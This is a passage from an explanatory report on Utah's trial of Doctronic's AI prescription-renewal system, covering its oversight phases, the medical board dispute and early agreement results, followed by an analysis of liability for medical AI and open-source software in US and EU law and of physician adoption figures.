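| Abaluck and colleagues | General primary care | Physicians who did not use the AI's advice | Any injury, since the advice never affected treatment |
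| Chan and Chen | Emergency care | Nurse practitioners alone | One extra death per 900 patients |

Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in such rare events could require more than 100,000 patients. They decided against extending their trial, partly because of the cost. Even a trial of that size would not show how safe the AI is without supervision if a clinician could overrule it, because the clinician might prevent injuries that the AI would otherwise cause. Fourteen days is also too short to reveal a missed cancer or a badly treated case of high blood pressure.

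Researchers would need to follow patients treated by AI alone and compare them with similar patients treated by physicians, since physicians also cause rare injuries. The safest place to start is a narrow task with quick, measurable results. Utah has begun gathering this kind of evidence on prescription renewals.

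## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. At first a physician approves every renewal. Under the plan, the AI would later send renewals to pharmacies by itself, and physicians would check a sample. In April most members of the state's medical board asked for the trial to stop, and the state refused.

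### A promise not to enforce the law

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox. A company whose product might break a state rule can apply to the office with a safety plan. If the office and the agency that enforces the rule are satisfied, they sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the agency promises not to enforce the rule against the company for a limited time. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers at school and a tool that helps diagnose certain dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

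The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets out the trial's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces Utah's licensing laws, agreed not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice and not to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal was being the named prescriber. Defenders of licensure value it partly because it makes a particular person answerable, but a physician in that role does not have to answer to the state for the prescription. Patients keep their right to sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time.

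Utah cannot waive federal law, so under the agreement Doctronic must obtain any federal permission it needs. Software that makes treatment decisions for patients would normally count as a medical device. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The AI may renew 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. They include ibuprofen, antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor that can injure a fetus. The list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The AI is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

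### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The AI compares the label with the records of Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise it asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Then it applies clinical guidelines and recommends the renewal or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

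Physicians would check less of this work in each phase of the trial:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal directly, and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall results every year.

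The AI assists in the first phase and acts autonomously from the second, when a patient may have taken the first pills before a physician reviews the case. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10% of cases in the second phase, much less than the agreement requires.

The first two phases are too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of the 1,250 patients was seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be about one in 400. In the third phase, if the AI made ten dangerous mistakes in a month, the physicians could expect to see at most one of them. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no score the AI must reach before the next phase and leaves that decision to the office.

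### The board asks for a suspension

On April 20 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office recommending that it suspend the trial immediately, "pending further discussion". The board said it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started a drug that interacts with the one being refilled. It said patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years. The board also wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first.

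Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. One physician and the board's two public members did not sign.

The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The heads of the licensing division and the AI office declined to suspend the trial because a physician was still approving every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and added safeguards before the launch, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They reminded the board that its role was advisory, and added in a footnote that such letters should come only from public meetings.

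Neither letter addressed the other side's strongest argument. Suspending the trial in April would not have protected anyone from unsupervised AI, because no patient's renewal was unsupervised at that point. But physician review in the first phase did not resolve the board's concern about the later phases, when most of that review would end. The board also overstated the protection patients normally get, since Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, usually for up to 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation.

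On May 21, the board addressed the procedural complaint by ratifying its letter in a public meeting. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote with both public members present. Those two members explained why they had not signed in April, but the minutes do not give their reasons. The chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation is only as good as its information, and that patients sometimes leave out part of their history. A physician who renews prescriptions from a list has the same problem.

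The board then held a special meeting on AI in June. One member, the physician assistant James Sutton, said the discussion had started with how to do this and skipped whether to do it, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes. Representatives of the FSMB, the association of medical boards, said their guidance treated AI as a tool for clinicians and did not yet cover autonomous AI. Members also discussed forming a joint working group with the AI office. Zach Boyd, the office's director, later told Fierce Healthcare that the board and his office had set one up, and an update from the group was on the board's September agenda.

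### How much the AI knows about the patient

Critics had also complained that the AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. It does not reliably show a failing kidney, a pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considered three responses:

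- Require the records, or a free video visit with a clinician, before the AI may renew anything.
- Require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the trial as it was.

The office recommended the second option. It noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the trial was meant to help. It also argued that clinicians often approve ordinary renewals with little information. In many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen.

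The memorandum describes the limits of this comparison. An emergency doctor who lacks the records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember the patient. Records matter most for long-term illnesses, which Doctronic's patients have.

The office also based its recommendation on the claim that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memorandum proposed that Doctronic obtain a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a common blood-pressure drug, and current laboratory results before renewing three drugs that prevent clots. This suggests that the list still included some drugs for which the AI needs test results.

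Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about specific drugs, and the office acted on some of them. It proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and barring the AI from renewing short courses of steroids. It also wanted Doctronic to delete a disclaimer of malpractice liability. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the board, the office reported that it had removed one drug and tightened the requirements on records. The experts who vetted the list before the launch had left flecainide on it, so the board had good reason to ask for an earlier look.

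### Objections from outside Utah

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board on June 25, asking it to oppose autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and equitable. The college wanted studies to check whether the AI misses significant problems, because an AI and a physician can agree and both be wrong. A good trial could meet these conditions. But the college also asked for "appropriate physician oversight" without saying whether checking a sample of renewals would qualify, so it could still object after a successful trial.

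The consumer group Public Citizen had already backed the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). On July 30, it and ten other organisations wrote to the FSMB, asking it to urge all medical boards to oppose AI renewal systems until someone had reviewed their safety and legality. In Public Citizen's *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, the groups argued that officials who specialise in technology should defer to medical boards on patient safety. They also warned that physicians under pressure to work quickly might approve whatever the AI recommended, and wanted companies to record when clinicians overrule it.

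Only a few of the 11 groups represent people who treat patients. The others include the welfare organisation Social Security Works and the AFT, a union of teachers, health workers and public employees. A wish to protect physicians' incomes cannot explain why these groups objected, though unions may worry about other jobs.

### What the first five months measured

In May the state published results from the first five months. The table applies the reported percentages to 100 requests.

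| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 4 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician was ready to renew | 2 |
| Escalated the case | The escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated the case | The AI was too cautious | 9 |

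The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of them. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first approved, they might have questioned some of them.

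All these figures measure agreement between physicians and the AI, not whether patients stayed healthier or took their drugs more regularly. The physicians also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about. Similarly, in the Nigerian trial, outside physicians who read only the notes had a higher opinion of the AI's advice than physicians who had met the patients. Utah's reviewers did notice some missing information. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when they hesitated, they wanted the kind of information that medical records would supply, such as confirmatory laboratory results.

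Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been conscientious, but they worked for a company that wanted to reach the next phase. The office has started an independent review of the data, and its findings will be stronger evidence than the company's percentages.

Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The trial was still in its first phase, so the results probably come from no more than 250 patients. If each made one request, the AI recommended about 180 renewals. With that many, sampling error alone means the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 87% to 95%. Neither physician would have agreed with about five of the 180 renewals.

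About three months into the trial, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where its physicians and the AI disagreed, the company rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside security testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the office thinks the safeguards protect ordinary users.

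The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of the work of measuring them for later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that friction in getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Some of that friction is the price of the drugs, which faster renewal does not lower.

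The system may also change before physicians step back. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests now that it knew where the AI was too cautious. The office said it was in no hurry for that. A looser system would escalate fewer requests needlessly but might also approve more renewals that a physician would have stopped, so results from the first 250 patients would be a poor guide to its safety. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar whom the office now lists among its advisers, calls a related danger "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start.

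### Where the trial stands

About seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal. Doctronic says tens of thousands of people use its chatbot every day, but the first phase had covered at most 36 new patients a month if it kept to its planned size. Either few patients in Utah wanted the service or the state was deliberately moving slowly.

The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026, so the trial could continue only with the extension. As of early December, it was unclear whether the office had granted it or let the second phase begin.

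The wider programme has since grown. In October the state approved three more trials that could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The new work includes acne treatment and physical therapy after childbirth, and has outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Legion, Nolla and August AI have joined Doctronic in the programme, as have two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The office has also asked the medical board to help it assess about 40 other proposals.

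Several other states could legally hold a similar trial. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists active sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, and says their agencies may have similar disputes over who oversees clinical AI. Pavelle also mentioned Wyoming, and said Doctronic had talked to regulators in Arizona. A national coalition is preparing sandbox bills for the 2027 legislative sessions, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, slides from an August regulatory conference. Washington State's medical commission, by contrast, is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence.

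### How the four views read the dispute

Every board member who signed in April was a clinician and neither public member signed, which critics can cite as evidence that physicians protect their incomes. But Utah already has the arrangement these critics usually want, in which officials outside the profession decide and the board advises. Utah's physicians could therefore only make a request, whereas North Carolina's dentists could use official letters to frighten competitors out of business.

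Income is an unlikely reason for physicians to defend prescription renewals, however. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as a burden that leaves physicians less time to see patients, and Fooken and colleagues' model predicts little opposition to AI that displaces so few paid reviews. Fees explain the opposition better if physicians were worried about later losing income from the visits they require before renewing a drug and from managing chronic disease, which the company has said it hopes to do.

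After the board complained, the office removed a drug, asked for more information about patients and began to check the company's figures. These improvements are the best evidence for the view that physician oversight protects patients. But the state made them all without suspending the trial, so they support consulting physicians more than giving them a veto.

Utah's trial includes a supervised period like the one in Bergman and colleagues' plan for licensing AI, but Utah left out the plan's examination and let the developer, Doctronic, supply the supervisors. Doctronic also drafted the phases and proposed the drug list, which supports Bressman's fear that developers will "set the terms". The trial may still lead to a licence. One of the long-term models that the office showed the board is based on physician licensure, with training that the FDA would evaluate and a "digital residency" that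 the state would monitor.

Utah's trial offers the least to advocates of open release. The state has published the agreement and much of the correspondence, but outsiders cannot inspect the AI as they can inspect OpenAPS. The volunteer who wrote the blood-pressure program could hardly qualify for such an agreement, which requires the company to pay for identity checks, provide physicians, file monthly reports and cover any claims against the state. The advocates' complaint about delay also applies, since the trial had probably reached no more than 250 people in seven months, in a state where more than a fifth of adults have no primary care provider.

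## Who pays when medical AI or open-source software causes harm

Fear of a lawsuit can keep a physician from using an AI system that no rule forbids. In its 2025 comments on federal AI policy, the AMA called liability "a top issue for physicians". Programmers who give software away seldom worry about this, because an open-source licence disclaims responsibility for what the code does. But the disclaimer gives much weaker protection when people are injured, and a new European law will stop most companies that sell software from using it to avoid liability to them.

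### What an injured patient has to prove

Suppose a physician follows the blood-pressure program's advice to double a dose, and the patient faints and breaks a hip. To win a malpractice suit in the United States, the patient must first show that the physician owed them a duty of care, which is easy once treatment has begun. The patient must then prove that the physician breached that duty by falling short of the standard of care. They must also show that the breach caused the injury, so they would probably lose if they had tripped over a rug instead of fainting. Finally, they must have suffered damage that money can compensate, such as hospital bills or lost wages.

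A physician therefore owes nothing for a bad decision that leaves the patient unharmed, or for careful treatment that turns out badly. AI mainly complicates the second step. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019) point out in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?* that the legal questions become harder if neither the clinician nor the manufacturer can explain why the software recommended something.

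### Why the usual treatment is the safe choice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies ordinary liability rules to physicians who get advice from AI. It considers eight cases, which differ in whether the advice is standard care, whether it is correct and whether the physician follows it.

| AI's advice | Is it right? | Physician | Patient injured? | Physician liable? |
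|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows it | No | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Overrides it | Yes | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows it | Yes | No |
| Standard care | No | Overrides it | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows it | No | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Overrides it | Yes | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows it | Yes | Yes |
| Non-standard care | No | Overrides it | No | No |

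The physician is liable only in the two cases where they departed from standard care and the patient was injured, whatever the AI advised. The likely effect, according to MedTech Dive, is that physicians may use AI only to confirm what they have already decided. Patients would then lose the benefit of AI where its advice is better than current practice.

A hypothetical example shows how large that loss could be. Suppose AI recommends an unusual treatment for 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them, and that everyone who gets the wrong treatment is injured. If physicians follow the advice, 100 patients are injured and the physicians are liable for all 100 injuries. If they ignore it, 900 patients are injured, but the physicians aren't liable for any of the injuries.

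There is good evidence that physicians respond to the legal standard. The economist Michael Frakes (2013) studied states that switched from judging physicians by local custom to judging them by national standards. After the switch, the gap between those states' use of various procedures and the national average shrank by 30% to 50%. But physicians care about more than lawsuits, and the law is less rigid than the table suggests, since many states accept a treatment that a respectable minority of physicians would have used.

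The safe choice would change if using AI became standard care. For example, the radiologist Saurabh Jha told MDedge that if radiologists normally used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, one who missed a clot without using it could be at legal risk. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) predicts that the standard of care will evolve this way. If it does, the physician in the table who overrode good but unusual advice would become liable, and the one who followed bad advice would probably be safe.

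That would give physicians a legal reason to go along with the AI even when they suspected it was wrong, so a review requirement would catch fewer mistakes.

Physicians largely define the standard of care, so they can influence when it changes. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and colleagues encourage professional organisations to evaluate algorithms themselves, and want physicians to learn when an algorithm applies and how much confidence to place in it. A professional society that declined to endorse a good system would keep it legally risky without lobbying for any new rule.

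Courts occasionally find doctors negligent even when they followed customary practice. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court found eye specialists negligent for not giving a simple glaucoma test to a patient in her early thirties, although specialists did not routinely test people under 40. Few courts followed the decision, but in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law guide many judges, approved a standard that gives juries more room to find a customary practice negligent.

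### How mock jurors judge physicians who use AI

Most malpractice cases settle, and both sides base the settlement on what they think a jury would do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had roughly 2,000 American adults judge a physician whose patient had been harmed. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice.

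When the AI recommended standard care, participants were more lenient towards physicians who accepted the advice, which fits the table. But when the AI recommended something unusual, they were not similarly lenient towards physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Ordinary people seem more willing to excuse a physician for following AI than the legal rules suggest, so lawsuits may discourage the use of AI less than Price and colleagues feared.

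A later experiment is less reassuring for radiologists. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) gave more than 1,300 adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the brain-bleed story involved no AI, about 56% sided with the patient. When AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, 73% sided with the patient. The results for lung cancer were similar.

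A radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits would therefore gain little when the AI agrees with them and lose a lot when it correctly disagrees. They could protect themselves by acting on every warning, but this would lead to more unnecessary scans and biopsies. Bernstein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Participants blamed the radiologist less after learning how often the software was wrong.

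Participants in both experiments read short scenarios alone, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. A judge can also dismiss a weak case before it reaches a jury, so the legal rules matter more than these experiments suggest.

### What courts have decided

Few real verdicts are available to compare with the experiments. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar who advises Utah's AI office, and Neel Guha reported in 2024 that they found only about 50 American decisions about physical injuries involving software, and much of that software was not AI.

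In one of the closest precedents, Alabama's supreme court decided a wrongful death case in 2023 about a tool that screened patients for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This gives AI companies their own reason to want a physician involved in every case, because the patient can then sue the physician who made the final decision instead of the company.

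Other courts have been less favorable to developers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against Character Technologies go ahead after the suicide of her teenage son, who had used its chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The ruling was preliminary and the app made no medical decisions, but a patient injured by a medical chatbot could use the same argument. Martin Hilbert, who studies digital information at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

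### When no physician makes the decision

When autonomous AI treats a patient, there is no physician to blame, so the developer is the obvious defendant. Makers of drugs and devices usually satisfy their duty to warn by informing the physician, who is supposed to pass the warning on. A company whose AI treats patients without a physician would have to warn them directly. A patient who sued would have to show that the software was defective. A wrong answer alone does not prove a defect, just as a patient's death does not prove that a surgeon was careless.

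FDA review does not usually protect the developer from lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2008 that approval through the agency's most demanding review process blocks many state-law suits, but most AI devices reach the market through less demanding ones.

A hospital may be liable for its own mistakes in choosing, installing or maintaining the software. For example, British test sites had to adjust a mammography program to their own images, and a hospital that missed cancers because it hadn't done so would be in a weak position. Suing the state is seldom promising, since American states have broad immunity from lawsuits. Utah's agreement also makes the company cover any claims against the state.

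Some developers have accepted responsibility in advance. The company behind the AI test for diabetic eye damage, for example, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the software's diagnoses. This would be hard to do in general practice because nobody yet knows how often autonomous AI injures people there. If prescription renewals seriously injured one patient in 100,000 and each injury cost $1 million, the insurer would need $10 per renewal to cover the claims. At one in 400, which is about the highest rate still plausible after 1,250 cases without a serious injury, it would need $2,500. An insurer that cannot tell which rate is closer to the truth may refuse to offer a policy.

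Sweden avoids much of this argument because its patient insurance, which healthcare providers pay for, compensates people for avoidable injuries without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault. A Swedish radiologist who relies on AI therefore has less reason to fear a personal lawsuit, but it is still an open question whether the provider can recover the money from the developer.

### Whom the AMA would shield and whom it would charge

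The AMA has wanted to limit physicians' liability for years. An earlier policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, held that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for its failures, and that anyone who requires the use of AI must bear all resulting liability. The AMA's 2023 principles called for physicians' liability to be limited and to follow existing malpractice law, according to HIT Consultant (2023).

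The framework the AMA released on October 29, 2026 gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of AI's development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also objects to certain indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses commit one party to a contract to pay the other's legal costs and damages, so a hospital or practice could have to pay for a fault in the vendor's software.

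Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA asked for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required the use of a particular product would be responsible for the resulting errors. The AMA gives the example of AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

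There is a good economic argument for making developers pay for injuries caused by medical AI. It gives them a reason to look for faults before release, and they can fix a fault for every patient, whereas a physician can at best catch it in one. Hospitals generally agree that developers and vendors should monitor how the systems perform. The AMA's plan would also make hospitals pay for errors in products they require.

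But the plan is hard to reconcile with the AMA's insistence that a physician make the final decision. One argument for physician oversight is that it makes one person answerable. If physicians keep the decision and companies pay for the mistakes, patients lose some of that protection, and physicians have less reason to check the AI carefully. The AMA could reply that its shield covers only intended use, so a physician who ignored an obvious warning sign would still be liable. The strength of that reply would depend largely on whether the law counted careless review as intended use.

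Medical boards have taken a tougher position. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that principles from the FSMB, the boards' association, would make the physician "solely liable" for harm from these tools. Glenn Cohen, one of Price's co-authors, was surprised that the principles focused so heavily on physicians, and suggested that some liability should fall on developers and on hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly. A body made up mainly of physicians is unlikely to have proposed this to protect physicians' incomes, although the rule would also ensure that every AI system needed a physician.

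### What "as is" means

Under the MIT License, software comes "as is", "without warranty of any kind", and with a disclaimer of its authors' liability for damages. This wording removes promises that US law would otherwise read into a sale, such as the promise that the product is fit for ordinary use. If a photo editor crashes and a business loses a day's work, the business will probably bear the loss.

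Courts accept software licences that disclaim liability for financial losses because a company can test the software, buy insurance or pay somebody else for a guarantee. For bodily injury, the American sales code, which most states have adopted, presumes that limiting compensation is unfair when consumer goods cause the harm, though it does not presume this for commercial losses. English law goes further and forbids businesses to exclude liability for death or injury caused by their negligence. The injured person may also never have agreed to the disclaimer. A patient whose clinic uses a free dosing program has not accepted the program's licence, so the disclaimer does not settle whether the patient can sue.

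The volunteer who wrote the program still has some protection. American law generally applies strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, only to those in the business of supplying products. A volunteer could be sued for negligence, particularly if they told patients to rely on the program, but would rarely have enough money to make the suit worthwhile.

Injured people therefore tend to pursue the company that used the code. In 2017 criminals stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a flaw in an open-source component called Struts. The volunteers who maintained Struts had already published a fix, but Equifax had not installed it everywhere. The company later agreed to pay at least $575 million. If a hospital built a free component into its dosing software and a flaw in it killed a patient, the hospital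 would be in a similar position.

### Europe makes software makers pay for injuries

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Lawyers disagreed over whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive explicitly includes software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

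Several of its provisions suit cases about medical AI. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The company is also responsible for faulty updates within its control and for failing to supply necessary safety updates. The usual ten-year time limit rises to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

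No contract can exclude this liability, so an "as is" clause gives no protection against an injured person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some losses of private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a hospital whose billing software fails must still rely on its contract.

The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds the code into a product can be liable for its defects. If a German manufacturer puts a volunteer's dosing code into an insulin pump and a bug causes an overdose, the patient can claim against the manufacturer under the directive, even though its staff did not write the code, but not against the volunteer. A patient who downloads the same code and builds the system at home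 has no manufacturer to sue.

Google's MedGemma may not qualify for an exemption meant for software that anyone may freely use, change and share. Developers can download it free, but its terms restrict how they may use it, and Google is a commercial company. A hospital that substantially modified a model and then put it into service could itself count as the manufacturer.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, requires makers of products with digital elements to design them securely and fix vulnerabilities. Companies have had to report serious incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Volunteers who make no money from their code are exempt. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and do not face fines. A company that builds free code into its product must check the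 component and report any vulnerability it finds to the component's maintainers. A rule like this might have led to the Log4j flaw being found sooner.

Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act because the EU's device rules already contain security requirements. A company that builds open-source code into a device must satisfy those rules and can also face a product liability claim. An ordinary fitness app falls under the Cyber Resilience Act instead. Regulation and liability for commercial software in Europe are becoming more like those for medicine, while code that volunteers give away remains free of most such obligations.

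Neither law changes much for European physicians. A patient who blames a doctor for trusting AI still has to use national malpractice law or a compensation scheme. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Does liability slow medical AI or make it trustworthy?

Liability has not kept physicians away from AI in general. More than 80% of American physicians used it professionally in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026). But these figures include uses such as writing up notes, where a mistake is less likely to injure anyone. They don't show how many physicians ignored good AI advice because it recommended an unusual treatment.

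For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people, six of them in medicine, about why professionals do or do not use AI that their employers already provide. The reasons included personal liability, doubts about accuracy, unexplained answers and the effect on workload. The study is too small to measure how much liability matters. Even Ehrenfeld, whose organisation wants the law changed, said it was "too early to tell" when TechNation asked him whether unsettled policy was holding physicians back.

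Defenders of liability argue that it gives hospitals a reason to trust a product they cannot inspect, because a company that must pay for injuries stands to lose money if its software is unsafe. Yet malpractice law is an unreliable check on quality. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records in New York in the 1980s, estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. The threat of lawsuits also has not ensured that hospitals test AI before they use it. According to Medical Brief's report on a 2025 *JAMA* summit on AI, "the tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated".

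The argument that liability slows medical AI is strongest for AI that recommends unusual treatment, because the physician takes the legal risk and the patient gets most of the benefit. Moving more of that risk to developers would help, and a well-insured company could then credibly promise hospitals that it would pay for harm. But compulsory insurance would be much harder for a start-up to afford than for Google. If lawmakers required it of everyone who releases a medical model, volunteers would need an insurer's approval before they could publish their code.

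## Which barriers set the pace of medical AI

American physicians have adopted AI about as fast as programmers have, mostly for paperwork and looking things up. Very few let it diagnose or prescribe by itself. Licensing and lobbying might explain why, but autonomous AI usually also needs FDA clearance, payment, access to medical records and good evidence. A product that lacks any of these can stall even if every physician supports it.

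### What the adoption figures count

The best-known figure for physicians' use of AI, 81%, is too high. It comes from the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), which reported a rise from 38% in 2023. But in the detailed results of the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the 81% covers "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% of physicians who named at least one use of AI in their practice with the 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice offered. TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026) also gives 72%. The 2023 survey did not offer "unsure" as an answer, so the fairer comparison is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Even this rise may be slightly exaggerated, because the AMA expanded its list of possible uses from 15 to 17.

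The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. About 30% of physicians used AI to draft care plans, discharge instructions or progress notes. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

Hospitals show a similar pattern. In a late 2024 survey of 43 American health systems by Eric Poon and colleagues, all had at least begun work on AI scribes, which draft a note from a recording of the visit. Nine in ten had AI for medical images somewhere in the organisation, but few reported much success with AI for diagnosis.

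About a third of Americans turn to chatbots for medical guidance, according to the health research group KFF, cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026). They often don't tell their physicians. In the AMA's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients used AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them about it.

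In surveys of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

| Group | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US physicians, early 2026 | 72% | Named at least one use of AI in their practice |
| US physicians, early 2026 | 17% | Use AI to help with diagnosis |
| US health systems, late 2024 | 90% | Have imaging AI in at least part of the organisation |
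| Americans, 2026 | About a third | Turn to chatbots for medical guidance |
| Programmers, mid-2025 | 79% | Use AI tools at work, even if rarely |
| AI devices, September 2026 | Over 1,500 | Have FDA authorisation, whether or not anyone uses them |

The figures for physicians and programmers both count any use of AI reported by people who chose to respond. On that measure physicians are only slightly behind, so licensing can hardly have slowed their use of AI as a tool. The two fields differ much more in what they let AI finish alone. A programmer can have an AI agent write code, test it and fix whatever fails, then discard the result if it is bad, but a physician cannot take back a dose that the patient has swallowed.

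### An autonomous test with every permission

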